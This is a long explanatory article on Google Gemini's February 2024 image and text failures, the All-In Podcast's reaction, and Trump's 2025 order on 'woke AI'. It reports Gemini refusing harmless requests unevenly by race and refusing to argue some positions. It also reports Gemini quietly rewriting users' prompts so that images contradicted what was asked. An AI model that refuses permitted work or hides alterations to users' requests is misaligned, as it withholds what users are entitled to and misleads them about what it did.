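# The All-In Podcast and the "woke AI" critique: from Google Gemini to a presidential order

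## What did Google's Gemini do in February 2024, and why?

Critics, mostly on the American right, use "woke AI" to describe AI models that they believe put left-wing positions, especially on race and gender, ahead of accuracy. They include the hosts of the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show that venture capitalists Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg started in March 2020. The hosts took a failure of Google's Gemini in February 2024 as proof that AI companies build ideology into their products. Sacks later advised the White House on AI, and in July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" at an event that the podcast co-hosted.

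Gemini is Google's chatbot, formerly called Bard. It is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns patterns from a large amount of text and answers a request, or prompt, by generating text. After the main training run, developers usually tune the model, which means training it further to shape how it answers and what it refuses. They also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. In prompt rewriting, software changes or adds to the user's request before the model receives it. In February 2024, Gemini used a separate model, Imagen 2, to generate pictures from written descriptions.

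### The pictures, the refusals and the pause

Google enabled Gemini to make pictures of people at the start of February 2024, and complaints began within about a week. According to Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024), on 9 February a Reddit user posted Gemini's response to a request for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman, which showed a woman who was not white. On 19 February an X user posted Gemini's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women, most of them women of colour. A post the next day showing Gemini's pictures of a pope drew 18 million views.

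Critics found their best examples in requests for historical images. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which a request for a Founding Father of America returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account showed a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as pope. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* reports similar results from tests at The Verge. A request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what looked like Black and Native American women, although the first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922. A colleague's request for a German soldier from 1943 returned what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

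In other tests, though, Robertson's own request for the Founding Fathers returned almost only white men, and a Post reporter got white people when asking for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man. None of these tests measured how often the fault occurred, so its extent is unknown. The disputed pictures were also not all equally wrong. As Robertson pointed out, an all-white set of images makes sense for German soldiers of 1943 but much less for "an American woman", where the question is how a few invented portraits should represent a diverse population.

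Gemini also refused some requests. In tests reported in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, it refused to show a picture of a white person and gave a reply about harmful stereotypes. It also refused to show a Black person, but offered pictures celebrating Black achievement and then supplied them. It supplied similar pictures for Native Americans and Asians, but not for white people. For one X user, Gemini produced a picture of a Black family but, when asked for a white family, replied that it could not specify ethnicity or race.

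Google conceded on 21 February that the historical pictures were "missing the mark", and the next day it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. On 23 February, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised and explained the fault on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). In a memo to staff on 27 February, published in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai acknowledged that some responses had "shown bias" and promised structural changes, a better launch process and more adversarial testing. In early March, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said "We definitely messed up on the image generation" and attributed this mostly to a lack of thorough testing, according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,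 2024).

Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, since the pause, against 0.3% for the S&P 500 index. It is hard to attribute the whole gap to the pictures. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* linked the fall on Monday 26 February to a wider worry that AI would damage Google's search business. The size of the drop also depends on the dates chosen. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counted a decline of only 1.5% over five days.

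Demis Hassabis, head of the research division Google DeepMind, said on that same Monday that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly" and hoped to restore it within a few weeks, Quartz reported. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates its return to 28 August, six months later. By then Google had a new image model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company offered pictures of people first to paying users and in English, and did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable individuals.

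### From the request to the picture

Raghavan named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and it produced the wrong pictures because this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive. In Raghavan's examples, a request for someone walking a dog may well return people of several ethnicities, while "a white veterinarian with a dog" should return exactly that.

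The most detailed account of the machinery comes from Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, and it goes well beyond anything in Raghavan's explanation. Quartz described a user who asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king". If Pirate Wires has the design right, that request travelled roughly as follows:

1. The user typed the request into the chat. Gemini identified it as a request for a picture and sent it to a smaller LLM that existed only to rewrite prompts.
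2. The smaller LLM replaced the request with several more specific ones. In Pirate Wires' example, "show me an auto mechanic" turns into an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and others. The king would have turned into several rulers of different ethnicity and sex.
3. The rewritten requests went to a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from random noise and refines it until it fits a description. After a check against ordinary safety rules, this model drew what the new text described.
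4. The user saw the pictures without the rewritten text. In this case they showed a female ruler and men of various races.

The second step causes the damage. Adding some variety does no harm when the prompt is "auto mechanic," which leaves ethnicity open, but "medieval British king" largely settles it, and the user had even asked for accuracy. Researchers at Stanford later called the missing ability contextual awareness, which Stanford Law School's *AI Fairness Through Difference Awareness* explains as differentiating between groups only when a model should.

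Raghavan wrote about tuning but did not mention prompt rewriting, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the company's account a "partial explanation". Journalists described the rewriting with differing confidence. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" into requests. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated the rewriting as fact but showed no evidence.

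Some indirect evidence suggests that the system added text to users' prompts. Know Your Meme reproduces a reply to a user who asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini would not draw them but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the visible request mentioned none. Other users reported that if they asked for a king "with a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished, words they had never typed appeared on the sign.

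Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, suggested another mechanism to the Post. Google might have generated, say, ten pictures per request and ranked those showing darker skin first, so that the four displayed were mostly of that kind. This fits the evidence less well, because sorting finished pictures would not put new words into a reply or onto a sign. Prompt rewriting is therefore the likelier explanation, though the account of its exact design depends on Pirate Wires's reporting. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* documents an LLM that rewrites requests for later Imagen models, but that LLM is meant to add detail, and the document is not evidence about Gemini in February 2024.

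Raghavan's second explanation is also incomplete. A model that is merely too cautious about race should refuse to depict a Black family as well as a white one. The essay on LessWrong called Google's explanation disingenuous partly because it did not explain how the refusals came about.

### Why developers correct image models

Even without correction, an image generator can produce results more skewed than society itself. It tends to return whatever its training data most often pairs with a word, and that data comes largely from American and European websites. An earlier Post investigation asked Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source image model, for a person receiving social services. The model produced only non-white and mostly darker-skinned people, although 63% of food stamp recipients in US census data were white and 27% were Black. Robertson noted that in the same investigation, a request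 for "a productive person" produced only white figures, nearly all of them men.

OpenAI faced the problem in 2022, when users of its image generator DALL-E 2 noticed that the prompt "CEO" usually produced images of white men. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI began that July to insert words such as "Black" or "female" into prompts without showing them to users. The first results were sometimes awkward, and OpenAI refined the method over time. The Post explained that such rules cost less than filtering billions of captioned images or tuning the model again. Mitchell would rather see developers fix the data.

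Varying the people in pictures also has a commercial purpose. A chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or what sort of person they have in mind, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them, Platformer argued. Rewriting a prompt does not always add this variety, though. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes a machine-written prompt for a picture of rich people that mentioned chandeliers and champagne but not diversity, and the resulting picture lacked ethnic variety.

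### The disputed text answers

With the pictures gone, users turned to Gemini's written answers. The best-known was its reply to a question comparing Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. The Press and Journal reported that Gemini said there was "no right or wrong answer". The statistician Nate Silver got a similar reply. Other users collected examples of Gemini refusing to promote meat or to write a brief for fossil fuels.

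Gemini's written answers do not involve an image model, so a method for diversifying pictures of people cannot explain them. Tuning is the more plausible cause, but Raghavan's explanation covered only images, and Pichai's memo acknowledged problems with text without giving a cause.

The evidence is also weaker. Many examples were single screenshots of questions that users had designed to embarrass Google. The LessWrong essay, which gathered dozens of them, noted that the same request could fail once and succeed the next time, and that Google had already patched several by 27 February. Its paired examples are more telling because they help distinguish a slant from overcaution, which would lead Gemini to refuse both sides of a question. For instance, Gemini would argue for not having children but was at best reluctant to argue for having them.

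Brin said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" but had not intended it to. He said any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, would give some answers that feel far left if people tested it deeply enough.

### Poor testing or company culture

Google described this as an engineering failure. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, largely agreed, saying that nobody at Google had set out to depict the pope as a woman and that the company was rushing when its attempt to reduce bias went wrong. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people responsible probably lacked both the time and the resources.

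Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, came to a harsher conclusion. He had at first blamed Google's fear of bad press about bias. Gemini's text answers changed his mind, because a timid company would hardly let its product give such opinions, and the opinions all seemed to come from one political viewpoint. He compared Google to Microsoft, whose staff staged a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010 because years of Windows dominance had shielded them from reality. He argued that dominance in search had similarly let people at Google believe they had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted the company to remove employees who saw it as a vehicle for their politics, along with the managers who had failed to restrain them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

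The failing requests were ordinary, which is a problem for Google's explanation. Silver, whom Thompson quotes, called a request for Vikings "the base case, not an edge case". A tester who typed in a handful of historical subjects would probably have found the fault, so "not enough testing" does not explain why nobody tried, or why nobody objected. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, interviewed former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning policies to widen representation and reduce discrimination, ahead of excellence. An essay in Time offered nearly the opposite guess, that the specialists best able to foresee how people would use the tool had too little influence at Google.

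Thompson infers motive from the outputs and from a video, leaked in 2018, of a staff meeting at which executives lamented the result of the 2016 election, but identifies no decision to produce these pictures. Google also withdrew them within days of the outcry, which would be odd if the company had wanted them. Google admits that it deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people. The Black German soldiers look like an accidental result of that choice, and a shared outlook among staff could explain why they didn't catch it. The LessWrong essay concluded that outsiders may never learn how much was deliberate and how much was due to dysfunction.

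## What did the All-In hosts conclude from the Gemini failure?

The All-In hosts discussed Gemini in two consecutive episodes. E167 came out on 23 February 2024, the day after Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The hosts spent about 28 minutes on whether Google was "too woke to function as search gets disrupted by AI", according to the show notes (All-In, 2024). E168 followed on 1 March, three days after Pichai's memo to staff. Its show notes list a segment on whether Google should fire Pichai, how much power Google's AI safety team had and whether layoffs might follow, and then a segment on how "bloated HR departments" slow companies down (All-In, 2024).

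Software-generated summaries of the episodes set out the arguments but rarely name the speaker, so most arguments can be credited only to the conversation as a whole. The summaries also contain mistakes. Recall's *E167* (2024), for instance, describes Groq, an AI chip maker, as a biotech company with a new cancer treatment. Summify's *E167* covers the same conversation, and points that appear in both summaries are more reliable than points that appear in only one.

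The hosts argued that Gemini expressed the values of the people who built it, and that Google put social benefit ahead of accuracy. They thought this mattered more now that Google was starting to interpret information as well as find it. In E168 they added that this had happened because a small group inside the company could steer the product.

### Values, haste and intent

According to Recall, the hosts said that Gemini reflected its creators' biases and promoted a left-wing narrative. They also said Google had rushed the product out after critics had called it slow to launch products. Both explanations can be true, but haste explains only how the faults reached the public, not why they leaned one way. A model that was merely unfinished should have put white faces into African history about as often as it put Black faces into European history. Nearly all the published examples were of the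 second kind, although the people collecting them had little reason to look for the first.

Baker (2024) made a stronger claim that week in *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, arguing that the historical pictures "were not errors" and that Google had produced them deliberately. Google admits that it wanted variety, but not that it wanted this in historical scenes, and one bad product can't settle whether it did. Better evidence would be a written instruction, a test result that managers saw and accepted, or the same behaviour in several products after complaints. Critics have produced none of these for the pictures.

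The notes for E167 link to an article on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common tuning method in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The preferences of the raters, and of whoever writes their guidelines, can enter a model this way without anyone deciding to give it a political view. That supports the hosts' claim about values, especially for Gemini's written answers, but weakens the case for intent.

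The hosts also looked for an ideology behind the pictures. Summify lists social constructivism, which here means the view that race is a category made by societies rather than by biology. This part of the argument is weak, because a person can hold that view and still know what German soldiers looked like in 1943, and Google could have arrived at the same fix as OpenAI without any theory of race.

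### Google's principles

According to Summify, the hosts contrasted accuracy with "socially beneficial" answers, while Recall reports only the complaint that Gemini was biased despite Google's principles. The phrase "socially beneficial" comes from those principles, which Google published in 2018 and which the notes for E167 link to. Under the first three, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and be built and tested for safety, but no principle has accuracy as its heading.

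The text under the headings gives the hosts less support. Under social benefit, Google promised to try to make "high-quality and accurate information" readily available, so accuracy was part of social benefit. Nothing in the document gives earlier principles priority over later ones. The hosts have a stronger case if they meant that the principles gave engineers no rule for cases where the aims conflict. Someone deciding how to handle "medieval British king" would have found a warning against reinforcing bias and a promise of accuracy, but no guidance on which should take priority. It is also unclear whether anyone working on Gemini consulted the principles.

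Recall reports a related complaint that ideology had hijacked Google's original mission of organising the world's information and making it accessible. Pichai did not really dispute that Google should be held to that mission. Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, took his memo to mean that the company had betrayed its users' trust and its corporate mission.

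### From finding information to interpreting it

The hosts' best argument was largely nonpartisan. According to Recall, they said Google was changing from a service that retrieves information into one that interprets it. A search for medieval kings returns links to pages by many authors, and a reader who distrusts one page can open another. A chatbot combines such material into a single answer under Google's name, so the reader can't see what was left out and any slant is harder to notice.

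Gemini apparently rewrote users' prompts without showing them the changes. A company has less room to do this in ordinary search.

But the contrast is one of degree. Google has always ranked the pages it finds, and many people read only the first few. The hosts themselves complained that its ranking was opaque, according to the same summary. A chatbot that shows its sources also offers some of what search provided.

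This argument is also hard to reconcile with the segment's title. If Google was too woke to function and AI was already disrupting search, the company was losing power over the world's information rather than becoming its main interpreter. The hosts could reasonably fear either outcome, but the two call for different responses. A failing company needs better managers, while one with that much influence might need outside checks however well it is run.

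### A small group inside the company

Summify's *E168* reports the argument that a vocal minority at Google could dictate a product's direction, and that engineers kept quiet about problems because they feared being labelled. Some speakers called DEI staff "commissars", after the officials who enforced party loyalty in the Soviet army. They also mentioned an engineer whom Google had fired after complaints about political bias, as an example of what could happen to people who spoke out.

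Fear would help explain why such obvious mistakes survived until the launch, which poor testing alone does not explain. The former employees who spoke to Block and Reingold described a culture roughly like this.

But the evidence is mostly about careers. The notes for E168 link to posts including one by Shaun Maguire, an investor who once worked at Google Ventures, and Summify lists a story about diversity quotas affecting a promotion. Such a story may reveal a good deal about how Google treated its staff, but it does not show who approved the design of Gemini's image feature. The argument also conflated the AI safety team, DEI staff and the HR department, which do different jobs; an HR department does not normally tune a language model. The essay in Time had suggested the reverse, that specialists had too little say.

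This is also in some tension with the claim about values. If most engineers disagreed but were afraid to say so, Gemini expressed the views of a faction, not of Google as a whole, and Pichai's fault would be weakness rather than agreement with that faction.

The hosts seem to have differed over how much the Gemini failure mattered to Google's business. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E168* (2024), Friedberg observed that investors worried less about DEI than about whether Google could compete in AI. The same summary says that Google's shares were trading at 17 times expected 2025 earnings, cheaper than other large technology companies despite continued growth. That fits Friedberg's observation, since doubts about the future of search would lower the price whatever shareholders thought of diversity policy. The fall in Alphabet's shares is therefore poor evidence that investors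 had punished the company for its politics.

### What the hosts wanted Google to do

The first remedy was to make accuracy the goal. Recall's summary reports the view that Google should return to its original mission and become the "truth-teller" of the AI era. It also reports a prediction that the winner would be the company that made AI's probabilities as close to deterministic as possible. An LLM chooses each next word according to probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Reducing that variation would make faults easier to find, but it would not make the answers true, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

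The hosts also wanted to give users more control. They proposed that the model ask questions to learn what users wanted, let them customise the information they received, cite its sources, and set out the pros and cons of a topic instead of presenting one view as absolute truth.

It is hard to see at first how a product can be both a truth-teller and adjustable to taste. The two aims can be reconciled if they apply to different questions:

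- Who signed the Declaration of Independence has an answer, and no setting should change it.
- A request for "an auto mechanic" leaves the person's appearance open, so the user's preference can decide.
- Whether to have children is partly a question of values, and arguments on both sides are more useful than a verdict.

Someone still has to decide which questions get a direct answer and which get a list of pros and cons, and much of the original argument was about that choice. The hosts seem to have seen the difficulty. According to Summify, they discussed the flat Earth and the risk that a model trained on the internet would present conspiracy theories as fact. A list of pros and cons would mislead readers about the shape of the Earth. Recall also describes judging the accuracy of information as a challenge.

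Customisation alone would also not have fixed Gemini. The user who asked for a "historically accurate" king had already stated a preference, and the system did not follow it. Following explicit requests would have prevented that failure without a user profile. Citations would help written answers more than pictures, since an invented portrait has no obvious source.

Another proposal was to license training data. In E168 the hosts discussed Google's deal with the forum site Reddit, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and a similar one with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to Summify, they called such deals "TAC 2.0", after traffic acquisition costs, the payments Google makes to companies that send users to its search engine. A licence gives a developer the right to use text, but the text's accuracy depends on who wrote it, and Reddit's users are not a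 neutral source. The Gemini pictures also went wrong because of corrections Google added after the main training. Better data could have helped indirectly, by giving Google less reason to add them.

According to Recall, the hosts expected open-source models to gain users who wanted an alternative to biased models. Other developers can change an open model's system prompt or retune it, so no single company decides how it behaves. This gives users more choice but doesn't guarantee neutrality, since Stable Diffusion XL was open-source and still produced skewed pictures.

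In E168, the hosts considered new leadership, layoffs and a much smaller role for HR at Google. According to Summify, HR would handle onboarding, benefits and payroll, and outside lawyers would deal with harder cases. Pichai kept his job, and he and Brin were both guests on the podcast in May 2025.

### Would users simply leave?

The day after E167 came out, the columnist Ross Douthat considered a calmer response in The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024). On this view, Gemini probably did show what some people in Silicon Valley believed, but the world has no "single Truth Engine", and people would stop using Google's search bar if it gave answers like Gemini's. Douthat presented this as one possible reaction among others, not simply as his own verdict.

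The hosts' prediction about open-source models also depends on the idea that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Events in February 2024 partly support this idea, since Google paused the feature after public mockery and without any government order. But nobody has shown that Gemini lost many users over the pictures, and leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a search engine or an office package with AI built in.

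Users also have to notice the bias before they can leave because of it. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks forecasts made on the show, quotes Sacks as predicting that Google would respond to the backlash by making the bias "more subtle" rather than removing it. A small, steady tilt in answers about taxes or immigration would be much harder to spot than an image of a Black George Washington, so competition would do little to correct it.

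Sacks's forecast is hard to disprove because either outcome would fit it. If Gemini kept producing absurd pictures, Google was biased, and if it stopped, Google had hidden the bias. Screenshots cannot show whether the bias was hidden or actually reduced. That would take systematic tests that put matched questions from both political sides to the same model many times.

### From "woke" to "Orwellian"

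The podcast continued to discuss AI bias after 2024. An October 2025 episode ended with a segment called "Study shows AI bias", according to Speak's *NBA Gambling Scandal, Tesla Trillion Dollar Vote, Billionaire Tax, Amazon Robots*. The next month Sacks, by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated the complaint on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him calling the term "woke AI" "insufficient" because it trivialised the problem. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies, distorts answers and "rewrites history in real time" for a political purpose.

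The comparison dates from the week of the Gemini failure, when Thompson wrote that the pictures reminded him of *1984* and cited Orwell's lines about a state that destroys or falsifies every record. He later quoted the passage in Stratechery. One part of the comparison fits, since Gemini's users apparently could not see how the system had changed their requests, but other parts fit badly. The state in the novel destroys the originals so that nobody can check, whereas Gemini altered no records, and people caught its mistakes within days because the real history was easy to look up.

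"Lies" is also a more serious accusation than "woke". Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. An AI model can give a false answer because of its training data, its tuning or a hidden instruction, and the developer wants to mislead in only some of those cases. The Gemini pictures were false, but the available evidence does not show that Google wanted anyone to believe them.

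Benzinga reported that in May 2026 Sacks backed Elon Musk's complaints about AI bias and warned again that AI systems could lie. By then, much of the blame had shifted from Google's employees to the government. Sacks said the biggest danger was that government would use AI to "surveil us, control us, censor us", and he warned of a "marriage of government and corporate power around AI". He said President Biden's executive order on AI had promoted DEI values in models, and pointed to Gemini's image of a Black George Washington.

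Biden signed the order in October 2023, more than a year after OpenAI began adding words about race and sex to image prompts. The order therefore did not start the practice, though it may have encouraged companies to continue it. Sacks's concern about government power is easier to defend than his example. It would apply to any administration that pressed AI companies over their models' output, including the one he had advised.

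## How did the complaint become federal policy?

Trump opposed Biden's AI order before the Gemini failure. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. His target then was the government, and he accused the Secretary of Homeland Security of using AI to censor political speech. By July 2025 his target was the AI companies, and his remedy was a rule about which models federal agencies may buy.

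### From the podcast to the White House

Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024, and Trump was a guest on All-In on 20 June that year. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sacks said he never expected to go into government until Trump came on the show. The chapter list for All-In's *In conversation with President Trump* (2024) includes taxes, Ukraine, abortion and the border, but not AI. Trump raised the subject anyway. Gizmodo quotes him saying he had been talking about AI "the other day to David", which could mean David Sacks or David Friedberg. The remark does not show whether they had discussed political bias.

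Eighteen days later, the Republican Party (2024) adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party would instead support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". This was closer to the hosts' complaint than Trump's Iowa speech was, because it concerned ideas built into AI and not just government censorship. But the platform gave no examples and named no company, and the Republican National Committee would not explain the passage to reporters, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024).

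Trump appointed Sacks as his AI and cryptocurrency "czar" on 5 December 2024. *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment* (Trump, 2024) said Sacks would "steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship", so the complaint was part of his brief from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* noted that Sacks regularly spoke about "woke" interests that try to muzzle unpopular opinions.

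Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI free from "ideological bias", as quoted in *Trump's AI Executive Order and What it Means* (Adams, 2025). The new order gave Sacks's office a part in reviewing everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and called for an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

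Sacks wrote that plan over the next six months with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. According to Goldman, it had 28 pages and more than 90 recommendations, including one to keep ideological bias out of the LLMs the government uses. *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'*, a news report from shortly before the signing that iTiger reposted, cited unnamed people who called Sacks and Krishnan the architects of the order on such bias.

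### The signing

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed the order in Washington at an event called "Winning the AI Race". The event was hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Sacks took part as both a podcast host and the official responsible for the policy. The hosts interviewed Vice President JD Vance, cabinet members and the heads of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD.

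Trump thanked Palihapitiya, Friedberg and Calacanis by name. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he told the audience, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). He also signed orders to promote exports of American AI and speed up data centre permits.

### What the order requires

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) opens with a statement of purpose, which calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". It defines DEI in AI broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex and manipulating how models represent racial groups, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It then gives three examples without naming a company:

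- Asked for pictures of Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope, one model altered their race or sex.
- Another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, but made them for people of other races.
- A model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The altered historical figures and the refusal to celebrate white achievement both match the reports about Gemini, but the order attributes them to two different models, so a reader could easily conclude that the fault had appeared across the industry. The order also states that the historical pictures went wrong because the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements". Training is at most part of the explanation, because prompt rewriting, which is a separate process, probably contributed.

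After the examples come the rules. Agencies may buy only LLMs that developers have built in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and admit uncertainty where the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

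The rule against encoding judgments covers only what developers do "intentionally". If a model picks up a slant from its training data without anyone choosing it, the developer has not broken that rule, though the model may still fail the requirement to be neutral. Under the exception for users, an agency employee could ask for the best case for a diversity programme and get one, and a vendor could disclose a judgment instead of removing it. Secretly rewriting a request for a "medieval British king" would be harder to defend, because the user neither asked for the change nor saw it.

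The order's rules apply to LLMs, which it defines as models that produce "natural-language responses". They do not automatically cover image generators, the kind of system behind the order's first two examples. The order requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, to specify what agencies should consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI or to LLMs that they build themselves. OMB must also make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The order does not regulate what companies sell to customers outside the federal government, and its opening section advises the government to be "hesitant" about doing so.

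Agencies enforce the order through contracts. OMB had 120 days to issue guidance, and every LLM contract an agency signs after that guidance must require the vendor to comply with the principles. Agencies must also add the terms to existing contracts where they can. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. A vendor may meet the requirement for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. OMB should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

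### The hosts discuss the order

The hosts discussed the order again the following week in All-In's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*. Sacks called it "probably my personal favorite" of the three, because the hosts had "spent a couple of years on the show" discussing the problem. Calacanis was surprised and said it was the one people had mocked. He had earlier called it "red meat for the base".

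Sacks used two of the order's themes as examples, the Black George Washington and the reply about misgendering and nuclear war. A White House press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, uses the same two examples and leaves out the refusal to celebrate white achievement.

Sacks also compared AI bias to social media moderation. He thought the industry had been on track to repeat "that whole social media censorship apparatus" in AI, with worse results, because people usually find out when a platform censors them but a chatbot's users would not know. But platforms can also act in secret, as Sacks acknowledged that October when he complained that they had shadow-banned conservatives, meaning that they had hidden their posts without telling them. The harms also differ, because removing a post stops someone from being heard, while a slanted chatbot misinforms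 the person reading its answer.

Sacks agreed with Friedberg that private companies could still build whatever AI they liked. He said the drafters had been "very careful" about the First Amendment, and that the government was only refusing to spend taxpayers' money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Asked whether he would impose neutrality by law, he said no. Yet he described the order as "a little bit of a shot across the bow of the Silicon Valley companies". He evidently hoped it would influence companies' behaviour more generally, and a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may well change it for both.

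Friedberg then asked whether biased models were still a widespread concern. Sacks said the concern had been much bigger six months earlier. He said "woke" had fallen out of favour since Trump's election and seemed to be "going away on its own", and that the order would make sure it "doesn't come back from the dead". That is a much weaker justification than an "existential threat". Sacks attributed the improvement to a "vibe shift" and cited no measurements, so his account is not good evidence that the models had changed, but it shows that the order's main advocate saw it largely as a precaution.

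### Checking the claim about Biden's order

Sacks told listeners that the Gemini failure "wasn't an accident", because Biden's order had "something like 20 pages of language" encouraging DEI values in AI models. He added that Biden's officials had not distinguished between what the government buys and what private companies build.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, gave the wrong page count when he called it a 110-page order in a statement to the news site Nextgov/FCW, which Defense One quotes. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and its section on equity and civil rights takes up about three of them. Thierer presumably had a version with less text on each page, but even at 110 pages, the section would fill only about nine.

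Most of that section deals with the use of AI to make or inform decisions about people in areas such as sentencing, welfare benefits, hiring and tenant screening. It mostly directs agencies to prevent unlawful discrimination in those areas. The order's phrase "diversity, inclusion, and accessibility best practices" comes from a passage on recruiting AI specialists to work for the government.

A few passages elsewhere come closer to what Sacks described. One required a health task force to plan for guidance on "equity principles" in health and human services technology. Another required OMB to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI, but these recommendations were for federal agencies. OMB also had to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These practices could include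 reducing "disparate impacts", meaning unequal results for different groups, even if unintended.

Biden's order did require companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and red-teaming results. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The tests the order listed for immediate reporting included those on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Its general definition of red-teaming also included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so the reports could have covered bias, but the reporting requirement did not oblige companies to put DEI into their models.

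The order also covered the government's own use of AI in a separate section, so its drafters did distinguish between public and private use. A fairer version of Sacks's criticism is that the order committed the administration to "advancing equity" and asked for recommendations on applying its minimum practices to AI that agencies buy, which would have given companies hoping to sell to the government a reason to take notice. Trump's order uses the same kind of pressure to promote different values.

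### How much did the podcast matter?

The timing is weak evidence of the podcast's influence. The hosts attacked Gemini in February 2024, and Trump signed the order 17 months later. But many other people attacked Gemini in the same week as the hosts, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before any of this criticism. Michigan Public also noted that the complaint resembled an older conservative campaign, which claimed that social media companies had designed their content rules to silence the right. Trump used that campaign's language of censorship in both his Iowa speech and his statement appointing Sacks.

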